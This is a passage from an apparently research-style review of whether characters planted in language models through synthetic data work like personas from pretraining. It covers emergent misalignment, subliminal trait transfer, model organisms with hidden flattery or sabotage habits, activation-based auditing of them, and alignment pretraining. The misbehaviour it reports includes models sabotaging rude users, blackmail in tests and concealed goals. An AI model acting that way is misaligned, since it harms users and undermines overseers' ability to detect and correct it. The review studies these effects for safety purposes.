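They conclude that the selected content accounts for most of the misalignment. That holds for Gemma 3, where random seeds gave less than half the misalignment rate of the selected content. In Gemma 2, random seeds gave a rate of 3.75%, compared with 6.25% for the selected content, so format, phrasing and the rest of the procedure may have contributed more than the content did.

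#### Format or phrasing

Both kinds of training data had a user question followed by an answer. But only the synthetic answers were written as replies to their questions, and only they were worded entirely by a language model. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences matters. Training on human-written answers on the same themes could separate their effects.

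Other experiments suggest that the format of harmful training examples affects how much misalignment they cause. Li and colleagues rewrote such examples in another format while keeping their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into a function in a computer program. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, and requests for advice produced more misalignment than code did. A persona explanation would have to account for why the same bad advice reveals less about its author when it appears inside a program.

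The evidence on phrasing comes from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material such as insecure code and wrong answers to mathematics problems. Models that gave more incoherent answers also tended to be more misaligned, and misalignment was below 1% when they excluded models with too many incoherent answers. Training on harmful datasets had only slightly and inconsistently worse effects than training on harmless ones, and the "toxic persona" feature was barely active. GPT-4o also made minimal edits to the answers in four datasets. The changes were often almost too small to notice, but training on the edited answers produced less incoherence and less misalignment.

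Machine phrasing therefore doesn't cause emergent misalignment by itself. It may instead let a model learn from harmful content without losing its ability to answer questions. Wang and colleagues also don't rule out that more clearly malicious human text could have the full effect.

#### A pointer to an existing persona

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the role of the Assistant rather than teach a new one. On this reading, synthetic pairs that show the Assistant speaking like a villain are an efficient way to select that persona, because the model has already learned from the web how villains behave.

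This would explain why human documents could strengthen a feature without producing coherent misalignment, because the model might have processed them as text by or about villains rather than as evidence about the Assistant. It would also explain why pairs based on one model's feature worked on another model, since both were probably trained on similar web text. But the same results are compatible with a model learning a harmful way of answering questions without using a stored persona. The steering experiments show that the features existed beforehand, but they don't show that each one represents a whole character.

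If the pointer reading is right, a few synthetic examples can cause emergent misalignment because they point to a villain the model already learned from web text. The web did not supply the helper who talks about bees, so the success in training that character shows that synthetic text can also add new content.

### Subliminal learning

A model that writes training text can also pass on traits that do not appear in the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. In the basic experiment, the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without the instruction, and ask for its favourite animal. The students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than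 before the training. Misaligned teachers could also pass on misalignment through numbers.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared origin of teacher and student. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* sets out the idea in terms of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the teacher's parameters as

θ_T = θ₀ + εΔ

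Here θ₀ is the model from which both start, Δ is the direction of the change that gave the teacher its trait, and ε is the size of that change. Training on the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by some small amount δ. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

If δ points even partly in the direction of Δ and is small enough, this is negative, so the student moves closer to the teacher. It can then acquire some of the trait, even though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. The same change needn't produce the same trait in a student with different starting parameters.

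A model can pick up another model's preference from ordinary sentences as well as from numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. After another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest and compared it with a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher and the preference for eagles 11.1 points higher, but three other animals showed small or no effects. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases still raised the preference by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for tigers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

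#### How strict the shared-origin condition is

Recent work suggests that teacher and student do not always need to share an origin. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between small base models that differed in starting parameters, pretraining data, size or architecture. This transfer was usually much weaker when the students learned from number lists. Among Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among these was 35.3 points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

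In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was fragile even between copies of one model. It depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction chose wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used that instruction, but 12.9% when the test left it out. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so LoRA may not always be necessary.

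#### Related generators and students

In planted-character experiments, the model that writes the training texts is sometimes related to the model trained on them. The researchers used sabotage stories written by Kimi-K2 to train both Kimi-K2.6, from the same family, and GPT-4.1, from another company. Both models learned to sabotage rude users, so subliminal learning between related models can't be the main explanation.

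An invented habit is also unlikely to spread through subliminal learning. In those experiments the teacher has the trait, but a generator can write about someone obsessed with bees without having the obsession itself. The risk is greater for traits the generator does have, such as caution, political leanings or a liking for certain tasks. If a related student model becomes more cautious after training on stories about cautious people, the cause may be the generator's own caution rather than the content of the stories.

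Human web text contains no such signal from a related model, so a planted character may take hold more easily than it would if people had written about it. Testing the finished model also doesn't fully reveal what the corpus taught it. Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to plant a preference for bears in teacher models, stating the preference at the start of each document for some teachers and at the end for others. Both groups of teachers were about equally likely to favour bears. But when students learned from the teachers' word probabilities, those taught by the first group picked up much less of the preference.

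### Controls for the corpus

Experimenters have several ways to separate the character from the text that carries it. Each control removes some explanations and leaves others.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several unrelated generators | One generator's vocabulary, favourite plots and hidden preferences | Habits that most generators share, such as sounding like an assistant |
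| Human-written descriptions | Machine phrasing and signals from a related generator | Effects of the format, and damage from unfamiliar text |
| Synthetic texts seeded from random documents | An effect of the generation process alone | Differences in how the researchers selected the seeds |
| Swapped trait assignments | A habit that models pick up easily from anyone | Other differences between the characters |
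| Matched neutral characters | A general effect of training on such stories | Traits that the generator added together with the planted one |

The university experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows how swapping works. In one dataset, helpers from elite universities talked about otters and the others about octopuses. In a second dataset, the animals were the other way round. Suppose that GPT-4.1 paid no attention to universities but found otters easier to learn, and talked about otters in 50% of conversations and octopuses in 20%. The first dataset alone would seem to show a preference for elite characters. In the second, the elite characters' animal would be the octopus, at 20%. Averaged over both, each group would score 35%:

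Elite: (50 + 20) / 2 = 35

Non-elite: (20 + 50) / 2 = 35

The averages were 49.6% for the elite characters' animal and 21.7% for the other group's. A liking for otters can't explain this gap of 27.9 points, because it would have raised both averages equally. Inserting the university names late removed differences in the characters themselves, which the nonsense habits and swapping did not do. But each story mentioned objects such as branded mugs five to eight times, far more than a normal story would, so the experiment may exaggerate how much an incidental detail matters.

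A neutral control matters most when the trait is a preference the model already has to some degree. Before fine-tuning, Kimi-K2.6 had a 36% probability of choosing spreadsheet tasks over emotional support. That probability rose by 30 points after fine-tuning on stories whose helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, and by 7 points after fine-tuning on stories with neutral narration. The helpers' apparent preference therefore accounts for only 23 of the 30 points, and the other 7 came from some other effect of fine-tuning on the stories.

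Using several generators helps only if they differ in ways that could affect the result. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied datasets from which earlier researchers had filtered every explicit mention of a bias. They found that different generators seem to express the same hidden bias through different vocabulary, so a result that holds across such generators is unlikely to depend on one model's choice of words. But these datasets could also transfer a bias to a model from a different family than the generator, so using an unrelated generator is not a complete safeguard. Generators given the same detailed prompt may also produce much the same plot.

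Human-written descriptions would provide the most direct comparison with pretraining. Nobody appears to have compared a model taught an invented character from varied human texts with one taught the same character from machine-written texts containing the same facts. The Pangolin experiments don't make this comparison, because the variety in their descriptions came from ChatGPT.

The missing comparison is a bigger problem for premise 3, about pretrained personas, than for premise 4, about ordinary fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues note that language models wrote every fine-tuning dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. In this respect, planted corpora are more like the data whose effects persona accounts are meant to explain than like the web.

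## What narrow fine-tuning does to the rest of the model

Planted corpora, like the datasets that cause emergent misalignment, also cover a narrow range of subjects. A planted corpus may contain only descriptions of an invented chatbot, and a dataset that causes misalignment may contain only bad medical advice. Training on such a dataset, called narrow fine-tuning, can change how a model behaves on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. This is a problem for premise 3, that models store and select planted and pretrained characters in the same way. After narrow fine-tuning, a planted character may affect a model's answers because it is always active, even when nothing in the prompt fits it. A persona from pretraining is much less likely to be always active, because it shares its corpus with a vast number of others.

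### How narrow training differs from ordinary training

Narrow fine-tuning leaves most of a model's behaviour unconstrained compared with pretraining or the varied post-training of a commercial chatbot. Training penalises only bad predictions of the texts in the dataset. If those texts are all stories about helpers, the model can start giving odd answers about politics or get worse at arithmetic without being penalised. A broader dataset would contain examples that counteract these changes. Emergent misalignment may itself be a change of this kind.

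Narrow training can also make the planted subject too prominent. If every text in the corpus is about cakes, a model predicts the corpus better by treating cakes as relevant from the first word. It may then keep doing so in conversations about other subjects.

What a model learns from a narrow dataset may also survive a change of context less well than what it learns in ordinary training, though this difference is less well established. Researchers studying models that hide an ability until they receive a password compared fine-tuning with training from scratch in a toy experiment, and what the model learned was more fragile after fine-tuning. The Pangolin results also suggest fragility, since they depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

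Slocum and colleagues planted false facts in the chat-tuned model Llama 3.3 70B and found them much less fragile. The model mostly held to these facts when the researchers told it that its recent fine-tuning contained something false, and when a second model argued against the facts for four turns. In tests with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning also made almost no difference. Facts that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model that had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law in physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A habit of mentioning bees contradicts nothing a model knows, so by this standard it should be fairly robust. However, half of the training texts in these experiments were ordinary web pages, which made the training less narrow than usual.

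There are good reasons not to dismiss narrow experiments. A theory can predict that a result will hold under other kinds of training, as the parameter argument for subliminal learning does under certain conditions. Some models in everyday use have also been narrowly fine-tuned, since OpenAI, for one, has let customers train its models on their own small datasets. Even the post-training of leading chatbots is much narrower than pretraining, and arguably every stage after pretraining is narrow. A future model with a secret goal might also keep that goal active in unrelated conversations, in which case models with the same flaw would be useful to study. These points mostly support premise 4, because they make ordinary fine-tuning look more like an experimenter's, but they don't make pretraining look narrow.

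### Planted subjects in unrelated answers

When Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents alone, the models brought up the planted subject where it didn't belong. One set of documents falsely claimed that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had been approved smoothly. A model trained on them mentioned Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. When another user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model added the drug's trial results and a doctor whose sister had died of ALS.

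The researchers also asked models to identify information from their recent fine-tuning, calling it false in one version of the question and true in another. The models mentioned the planted fact about equally often in both cases, which suggests that it came up because it was prominent rather than because of any judgement about its truth.

The researchers reduced the problem by adding as many ordinary web documents as synthetic ones and by starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which they did not train the model to predict. The model could then learn to bring up the planted fact mainly after the tag. Even so, the fine-tuned models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

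Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 research note, describes similar leaks in other groups' model organisms. Researchers train a model organism to have a known unusual property so that they can study the property or test ways of detecting it. One collection, AuditBench, contains models with hidden habits such as flattering users or deferring to them. Some of these models learned their habits from documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI system from the fictional Nexus Research Institute.

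Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from such models, all versions of Qwen-14B, using opening instructions that did not mention PRISM-4. The fictional system or its maker, Nexus, appeared in 15.2% of the completions. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, which did not concern AI, technology or the model's identity. If the sample was representative, about 6% of all completions (0.152 × 0.41) mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus for no apparent reason. About half of the unrelated leaks also described the model's hidden habit as if it were a documented fact.

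In the published examples, the models write about PRISM-4 rather than speak as it. When the prompt asked what had inspired the author to write "this book", the flattery model answered that the inspiration was PRISM-4's tendency to offer personalised praise. The subject of the corpus leaked into this answer, but the model didn't flatter anyone. Counting such leaks is therefore a poor way to tell whether the model had adopted the character.

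Arcadia Alignment also reports that, compared with the models they come from, model organisms have less consistent preferences, follow instructions less well and predict web text less accurately. In one AuditBench model, the share of responses with properly formatted reasoning fell from 100% to 56%. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the team had trained the models without reasoning, in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. Another commenter argued that predicting web text is a poor test for a chat-tuned model, and that one should expect a model with an unusual character to follow precise instructions less well. That commenter accepted that the drop in consistent preferences might be real and that the planted habits are too prominent for realistic auditing tests. However, they saw no problem for research on character training or emergent misalignment.

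Prominence there matters little when the question is whether a model can learn a character, but a lot when the question is whether a cue led the model to select it. The leak counts may also be specific to the Qwen versions, since AuditBench's main results came from Llama models. However, another group of researchers commented that they had found similar leaks in many other public model organisms.

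### Traces on unrelated text

A planted subject can be active inside a model without appearing in its answers. In an early, informal look at the activations of models with planted facts, the facts seemed to be always active, even before any relevant question. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) investigated this systematically in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

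They ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 texts from a pretraining corpus, chosen without regard to the planted subject. At each of the first five tokens, they recorded the activations halfway through both models, subtracted one from the other and averaged the result over all the texts. For token position *j*, with *h* standing for the activations:

δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before fine-tuning)

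If fine-tuning had affected only the model's handling of the planted subject, these averages should reveal nothing about that subject.

To interpret an average difference, the researchers inserted it into the model while it processed a prompt that repeats words, and noted which words the model predicted next. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the type of training. The researchers also used the differences for steering, which means adding them to the activations while the model writes. When they steered a model with false beliefs about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a cake-baking method.

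The study covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers. To measure how much the traces revealed about the fine-tuning, the researchers asked GPT-5 to work out its aim for each model. In some runs they gave GPT-5 the predicted words and the steered answers, and in others it could only read ordinary answers and question the models. A second model graded GPT-5's conclusions from 1 to 5.

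| What GPT-5 could use | Questions allowed | Roughly the right aim (grade 2 or higher) | Specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

GPT-5 therefore learned more from the traces alone than from 50 questions without them. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes another method, which compares the models' output probabilities and recovers the subject from the same kinds of model organism. For the model trained to express a love of cats, it finds words such as "kitten".

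Minder, Dumas and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Since all the training texts share a subject, a model can predict them better by constantly representing that subject. To test this, they took models with planted facts and replaced one component of their activations, the one along the average difference from the original model, with the original model's values. The models then predicted their fine-tuning texts less well, which suggests that the constant signal had helped with them. Two of the three models became better at predicting ordinary web text.

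Ordinary chat training left no clear trace of this kind in three models, although the researchers had to substitute a public dataset for the unpublished training data. When they compared a model that had not been post-trained with one that had gone through both post-training and narrow fine-tuning, GPT-5 still identified the planted subject about as well as before, so by this measure a planted subject stands out more than all the changes from post-training.

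Narrow training doesn't always leave such a trace. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B biases on medical questions, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. Almost none of the words they read from the activation differences concerned the bias. This may be because they trained the model only to pick an answer, and included similar questions in which the bias did not apply. Stories and synthetic documents, by contrast, are about the planted subject throughout.

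### Diluting the planted text

An obvious remedy is to mix in unrelated text, so that not every example is about the planted subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web documents into 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact. Adding just 4,000 web documents weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 web documents, GPT-5's average grade no longer rose above 2, and with 80,000, steering did little to make answers resemble the fine-tuning data. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, some relevant words remained at every ratio.

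Dilution also weakened belief in the false fact, which the researchers scored by combining multiple-choice questions, open questions and a test in which the model chose between a true and a false account. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding only 4,000 documents removed the traces but also lowered belief. Belief fell much less in the two other models. Slocum and colleagues, who worked with a far larger model, found that dilution had no strong effect on belief. Still, a faint trace can mean that a model learned little, so a fair comparison needs models that show the planted behaviour equally often.

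Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using 61 model organisms built from two models with about 1 billion parameters. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. The researchers adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, organisms with the same quirk showed it at similar rates.

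Six of the seven training methods added the quirk after post-training, using documents, sample conversations or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, integrated method, the researchers repeated a stage of OLMo 2's post-training and worked the quirk into less than 2.5% of the examples, so there was no separate fine-tuning step. This is closer to how a trait might arise in a commercial chatbot.

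The integrated method generally produced the models that were hardest or second hardest to read with steering and with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The Italian food quirk was an exception with another technique, which turns activation differences directly into words.

Mixing in unrelated data gave no such consistent benefit. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing made the quirk much harder to read in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four. The proportion of unrelated data was ten times the proportion that was enough for Minder, Dumas and colleagues. Part of the benefit they saw may therefore have come from weaker learning, although the two studies also used different models and measurements.

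Readability fell much further when Szablewski and colleagues trained a model on answers from a model of the other family that had a quirk. The activation oracle identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. They suggest that the answers pass on the quirk without the unnatural style of the original training data. If so, planted traits are easy to read partly because of how the training data was generated.

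The quirks also rarely leaked into answers to unrelated prompts. The planted behaviour appeared in 0.14% of those answers on average, and in at most 1% for any model in the main set. This isn't directly comparable with the 15.2% for PRISM-4, which counts mentions of a name rather than a behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues had also tuned their training to limit leaks. Still, the result shows that a model can carry a readable trace of a planted trait while its unrelated answers stay almost entirely normal. Their study used small models and changed only one stage of post-training, so it did not test traits planted during pretraining.

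Mixing can leave marks of its own. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that adding chat data made their models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. With one chat dataset, bullet lists appeared in 11.1% of the reasoning texts, up from 1.5%. They recommend averaging the parameters of the original and the fine-tuned model instead:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_fine-tuned

Lowering *q* gradually restored the medical accuracy that one model had lost in fine-tuning. The planted bias kept about the same strength down to *q* = 0.8 and fell below the required level only at 0.6.

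### Always active or selected

A character that is always active can produce the same answer as one the model selects in response to a cue. Without the cue, their answers should differ, because the selected character should have less influence.

Two results pass this test, and a constantly active character would not explain either. GPT-4.1 trained on 100 of the sabotage stories gave harmful advice to rude users but never to polite ones. In the experiment with sarcasm and numbered lists, the rival's animal came up more often as the model took on more of the rival's manner.

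Results that don't depend on a cue, such as Kimi-K2.6's preference for spreadsheets or the extra cheating after documents about a reward-hacking Claude, are harder to interpret. Both experiments included a corpus on the same subject with the opposite trait, so the prominence of the subject can't explain the difference. But the models may have acquired a general liking for spreadsheets or a general tendency to cheat, without selecting any character.

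Prominence can also make a genuine response to a cue look more impressive than it is. In the experiment by Imran and colleagues, German replies in the prompt raised the rate at which GPT-4o called itself Pangolin from 49% to at least 84%. If these figures are treated as probabilities, the odds of Pangolin rose from about 0.96 to 5.25, so the German replies multiplied them by about 5.5. For a character that started at 1%, the same evidence would give odds of

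(0.01 / 0.99) × 5.5 ≈ 0.056

or a probability of about 5%. Many pretrained personas probably start much lower than Pangolin did. Experimenters who want to compare the two kinds of character should therefore report how much a cue changes the odds, as well as how often the character appears.

Emergent misalignment raises the same question, because the misaligned models also carried readable traces. When steered, a model trained to give risky financial advice answered a request for a joke by promoting high-growth stocks. A constant pull towards bad advice could explain some misbehaviour on other subjects without any malicious persona. When Minder, Dumas and colleagues retrained such models with ordinary chat data mixed in, the traces weakened but did not disappear. The misalignment also persisted, and its rate depended far more on the subject of the bad advice than on the mixing. Emergent misalignment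 can therefore occur even when the training data is not all harmful, but either a persona or the remaining constant pull could be responsible.

Premise 3 requires comparing how active a planted character and a pretrained persona are when the prompt calls for neither, and none of these studies makes that comparison. The existing results support the premise best when the trait depends on a cue and the training included plenty of other material. Researchers who compare activations also need to remove the constant shift before checking whether planted and pretrained characters look alike.

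## When in training the character arrives

Fine-tuning usually adds a planted character at the end of training, to a model that already has an Assistant. The model learned its pretrained personas alongside everything else, before it had any default speaker. Either difference could make a planted character unlike a pretrained persona.

Training on new text tends to weaken what a model learned earlier. A planted character arrives late, with no further training after it, so it may look stronger than it would after another billion tokens. It may also be shallower, if the model stores what it learns late in training as a small adjustment that further training can easily undo.

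The existing Assistant matters because fine-tuning may change it instead of adding another character. For example, stories about a helpful adviser may change a chat-tuned model's Assistant, which is already a helpful adviser. The stories in *Story Imprinting* also influenced a base model, so the Assistant isn't essential, but it could still affect how much of a character carries over.

### The difference in scale

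Each sabotage corpus in that study held 6,000 stories of about 750 words each, which comes to 4.5 million words, or roughly 6 million tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a fully open model, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training. Its pretraining text was about a million times larger than one sabotage corpus, and its post-training text was about 7,500 times larger.

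Between these stages, Olmo 3 went through midtraining, a final phase of base-model training on 100 billion tokens of selected text (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Many experiments that plant material "early" actually do so during midtraining, after the model has trained on most of the web text but before it has an Assistant.

If the 6,000 stories were spread evenly through Olmo 3's pretraining, they would make up about one token in a million. Researchers who move material earlier in training therefore tend to use much more of it, which makes their results harder to compare with those from fine-tuning.

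### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. They trained the last two on the ordinary text plus 5.5 billion tokens of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

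The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Only some of the questions described situations that also appeared in the synthetic documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
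| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The well-behaved AI character carried over to new situations, but the badly behaved one did not. Web text already describes many dangerous machines, so adding more may have had little effect.

The model pretrained without text about AI is especially relevant to premise 3, which concerns personas that no experimenter designed. Its lower rates suggest that what people have written about AI shapes how a base model plays an AI. The evidence is limited because the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including neutral discussion of AI, and the researchers trained each model only once.

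All four models then went through the same post-training, on about 4 billion tokens of conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept its advantage over the ordinary model, choosing the misaligned action 9% of the time against 34%. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI had been worse than the ordinary model before post-training, but it also ended up better.

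Tice and colleagues also tested adding synthetic documents later in training. One pair of models received 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, and another pair received the same documents just after midtraining. In the base models, later insertion changed behaviour more. After post-training, the model trained on good examples throughout chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only at the very end. The second model did nearly as well with one-eleventh as much synthetic text.

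The good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment, but a toy experiment suggests that the make-up of pretraining text can affect how far later misalignment spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on artificial tasks that each had two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled "misaligned". They varied that answer's share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%, aligned the model, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one subject area. As the share grew, the spread to other areas rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest. The tokens had no meaning and the model had no characters to learn, so the result is not evidence about personas.

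### A persona from the first token

Minder and colleagues designed a cleaner test of timing. They planted a persona through short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and totaled about 2.7 billion. The researchers trained one model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on them only in midtraining. To keep the training signal equal, they showed the late model the annotated documents again in midtraining but trained it only on the reflections. They then post-trained both models on the same 300,000 conversations, written in the persona's voice.

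In the 3-billion-parameter models, the early persona reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than the late one, which did no better than ordinary pretraining. In 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. Timing may matter more in larger models, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens refusals. If so, there is no single best time to plant a character, because starting early may help its values while starting late may help its refusals.

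The researchers also tested whether the Assistant could draw on traits taught only in pretraining. The persona's reflections cited articles of a written constitution. The researchers removed every conversation citing a given article from post-training, then asked questions that called for that article. The model with the early persona still cited it, on average, at 21% of the usual rate. Some of what the persona had learned therefore transferred to the Assistant, but most of the citing depended on post-training.

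These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tice and colleagues, who found little benefit in starting early. Their documents described AI systems from outside, while the texts used here were written in the persona's own voice. The post-training also differed. The early persona's advantage in the dilemmas depended on chat training in its own voice, whereas the conversations Tice and colleagues used were unrelated to their synthetic documents.

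### Stories before chat training

Anthropic has tried material closer in size to a planted corpus. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) usually started with the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, whose sizes Anthropic has not published. The researchers trained it on synthetic documents and then on a small set of ordinary chat transcripts. The synthetic documents came after nearly all the pretraining text but before the model learned to be the Assistant, whereas in most planted-character experiments the new material comes after both.

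Training a model on stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced misconduct in tests that give a model an incentive to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone. The stories did not target those situations and totaled only 14 million tokens, a little over twice the size of the sabotage corpus. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The comparison model in the story experiment had no extra training, so it is unclear how much stories about a different character would have reduced misconduct.

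The improvement from the constitution documents persisted when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Haiku-class models for harmlessness. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the Claude persona, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Teaching a model about a character before it learns to be the Assistant therefore doesn't guarantee that the Assistant will take on that character.

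### The same documents before and after chat training

To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same documents, one before chat training and the other after it, with everything else equal. Readers of an early version of the 6.9-billion-parameter study asked for a similar comparison, and its researchers said they hoped to run it. In the published study, even the models that received the documents late received them before chat training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when the interventions began within 600 billion tokens of pretraining, but starting earlier also gave the model more safety text.

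Two studies from autumn 2026 come much closer. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of the base model Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI system with a hidden concern for animal welfare, and then on 200,000 chat and reasoning examples. A control copy was trained on ordinary web text instead of the documents, and then on the same examples. For the late version, the study trained the finished control on the documents.

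Both versions treated the documents' invented companies and systems as real at about the same rate, 94 to 95%, but the late version showed the planted behaviour more strongly. On a 100-point scale, it scored 66, against 46 for the early version and 29 for the control. The late version was also badly damaged. It solved 3% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 92% for the early version, and its tendency to treat unrelated made-up names as real was roughly 30 points above the control's, compared with 5 points for the early version.

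So the late character was more visible, but the model was otherwise worse. Timing may not be the only cause, because the early version was trained on the documents mixed with an equal amount of web text, while the late version was trained on the documents alone.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) also matched the mixture. They gave a 12-billion-parameter model the same documents either before all of its chat training or after 90% of it, and kept the final task training the same. This is the comparison the readers wanted, but it was small, using 16 million tokens of documents and ordinary text. The researchers plot the results in an appendix but state no conclusion.

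| Study | Earlier insertion | Later insertion | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | During midtraining | Just after midtraining | The later model had an extra billion tokens of training |
| Minder and colleagues | Throughout pretraining | During midtraining | The later model saw the annotated documents twice |
| Nutter and colleagues | Before chat training | After chat training | Only the early version mixed in web text |
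| Baines and colleagues | Before chat training | After 90% of chat training | Nothing evident |

#### Separating the Assistant from the late arrival

Nutter and colleagues have another method, grafting, that helps to tell the two facts apart. They train the base model on the documents, record the change in its parameters, Δ, and add that change to the finished chat model:

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

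Here θ_base and θ_post are the parameters before and after post-training. A grafted model learned the documents without an Assistant present, but no later training has weakened what it learned. Any difference from ordinary late fine-tuning should therefore come from whether the Assistant was present during learning, or from adding the parameter change to a different model than the one it was learned in.

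The researchers grafted four hidden habits onto the public chat versions of two models. The grafted models showed at least as much belief in the documents' invented entities as the fine-tuned ones, but they showed the habits less, averaging 54 against the fine-tuned model's 61 for Qwen3-14B and 43 against 75 for Llama-3.3-70B. This would be expected if an existing Assistant gives a character something to attach to. The pattern is not consistent, though, because a grafted model in the experiment with the early and late versions scored 72, slightly above the late version.

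The damage is more closely tied to whether the model already has an Assistant character. The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on the documents at four points, before chat training and after each of three post-training stages. They then added each resulting change to the final chat model and measured how firmly it held its preferences. The unmodified model scored 61.3. It scored 63.4 with the change learned before chat training, and between 31.9 and 44.2 with the other three. The drop appeared as soon as chat training had begun, which suggests that some of the oddities of planted-character models come from overwriting an existing Assistant rather than from late learning in general.

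Nutter and colleagues also used grafting to study emergent misalignment. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model on bad medical advice and grafted the change onto the chat model, which then gave misaligned answers 0.13% of the time, compared with 15.0% after direct fine-tuning. Multiplying the change by three raised the rate to 15.8%, and most answers remained coherent. They conclude that the base model already has what it needs to generalise from the bad advice. That supports the persona account's claim that the effect comes from pretraining, but it doesn't show that what the base model has is a persona.

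### What later training wears away

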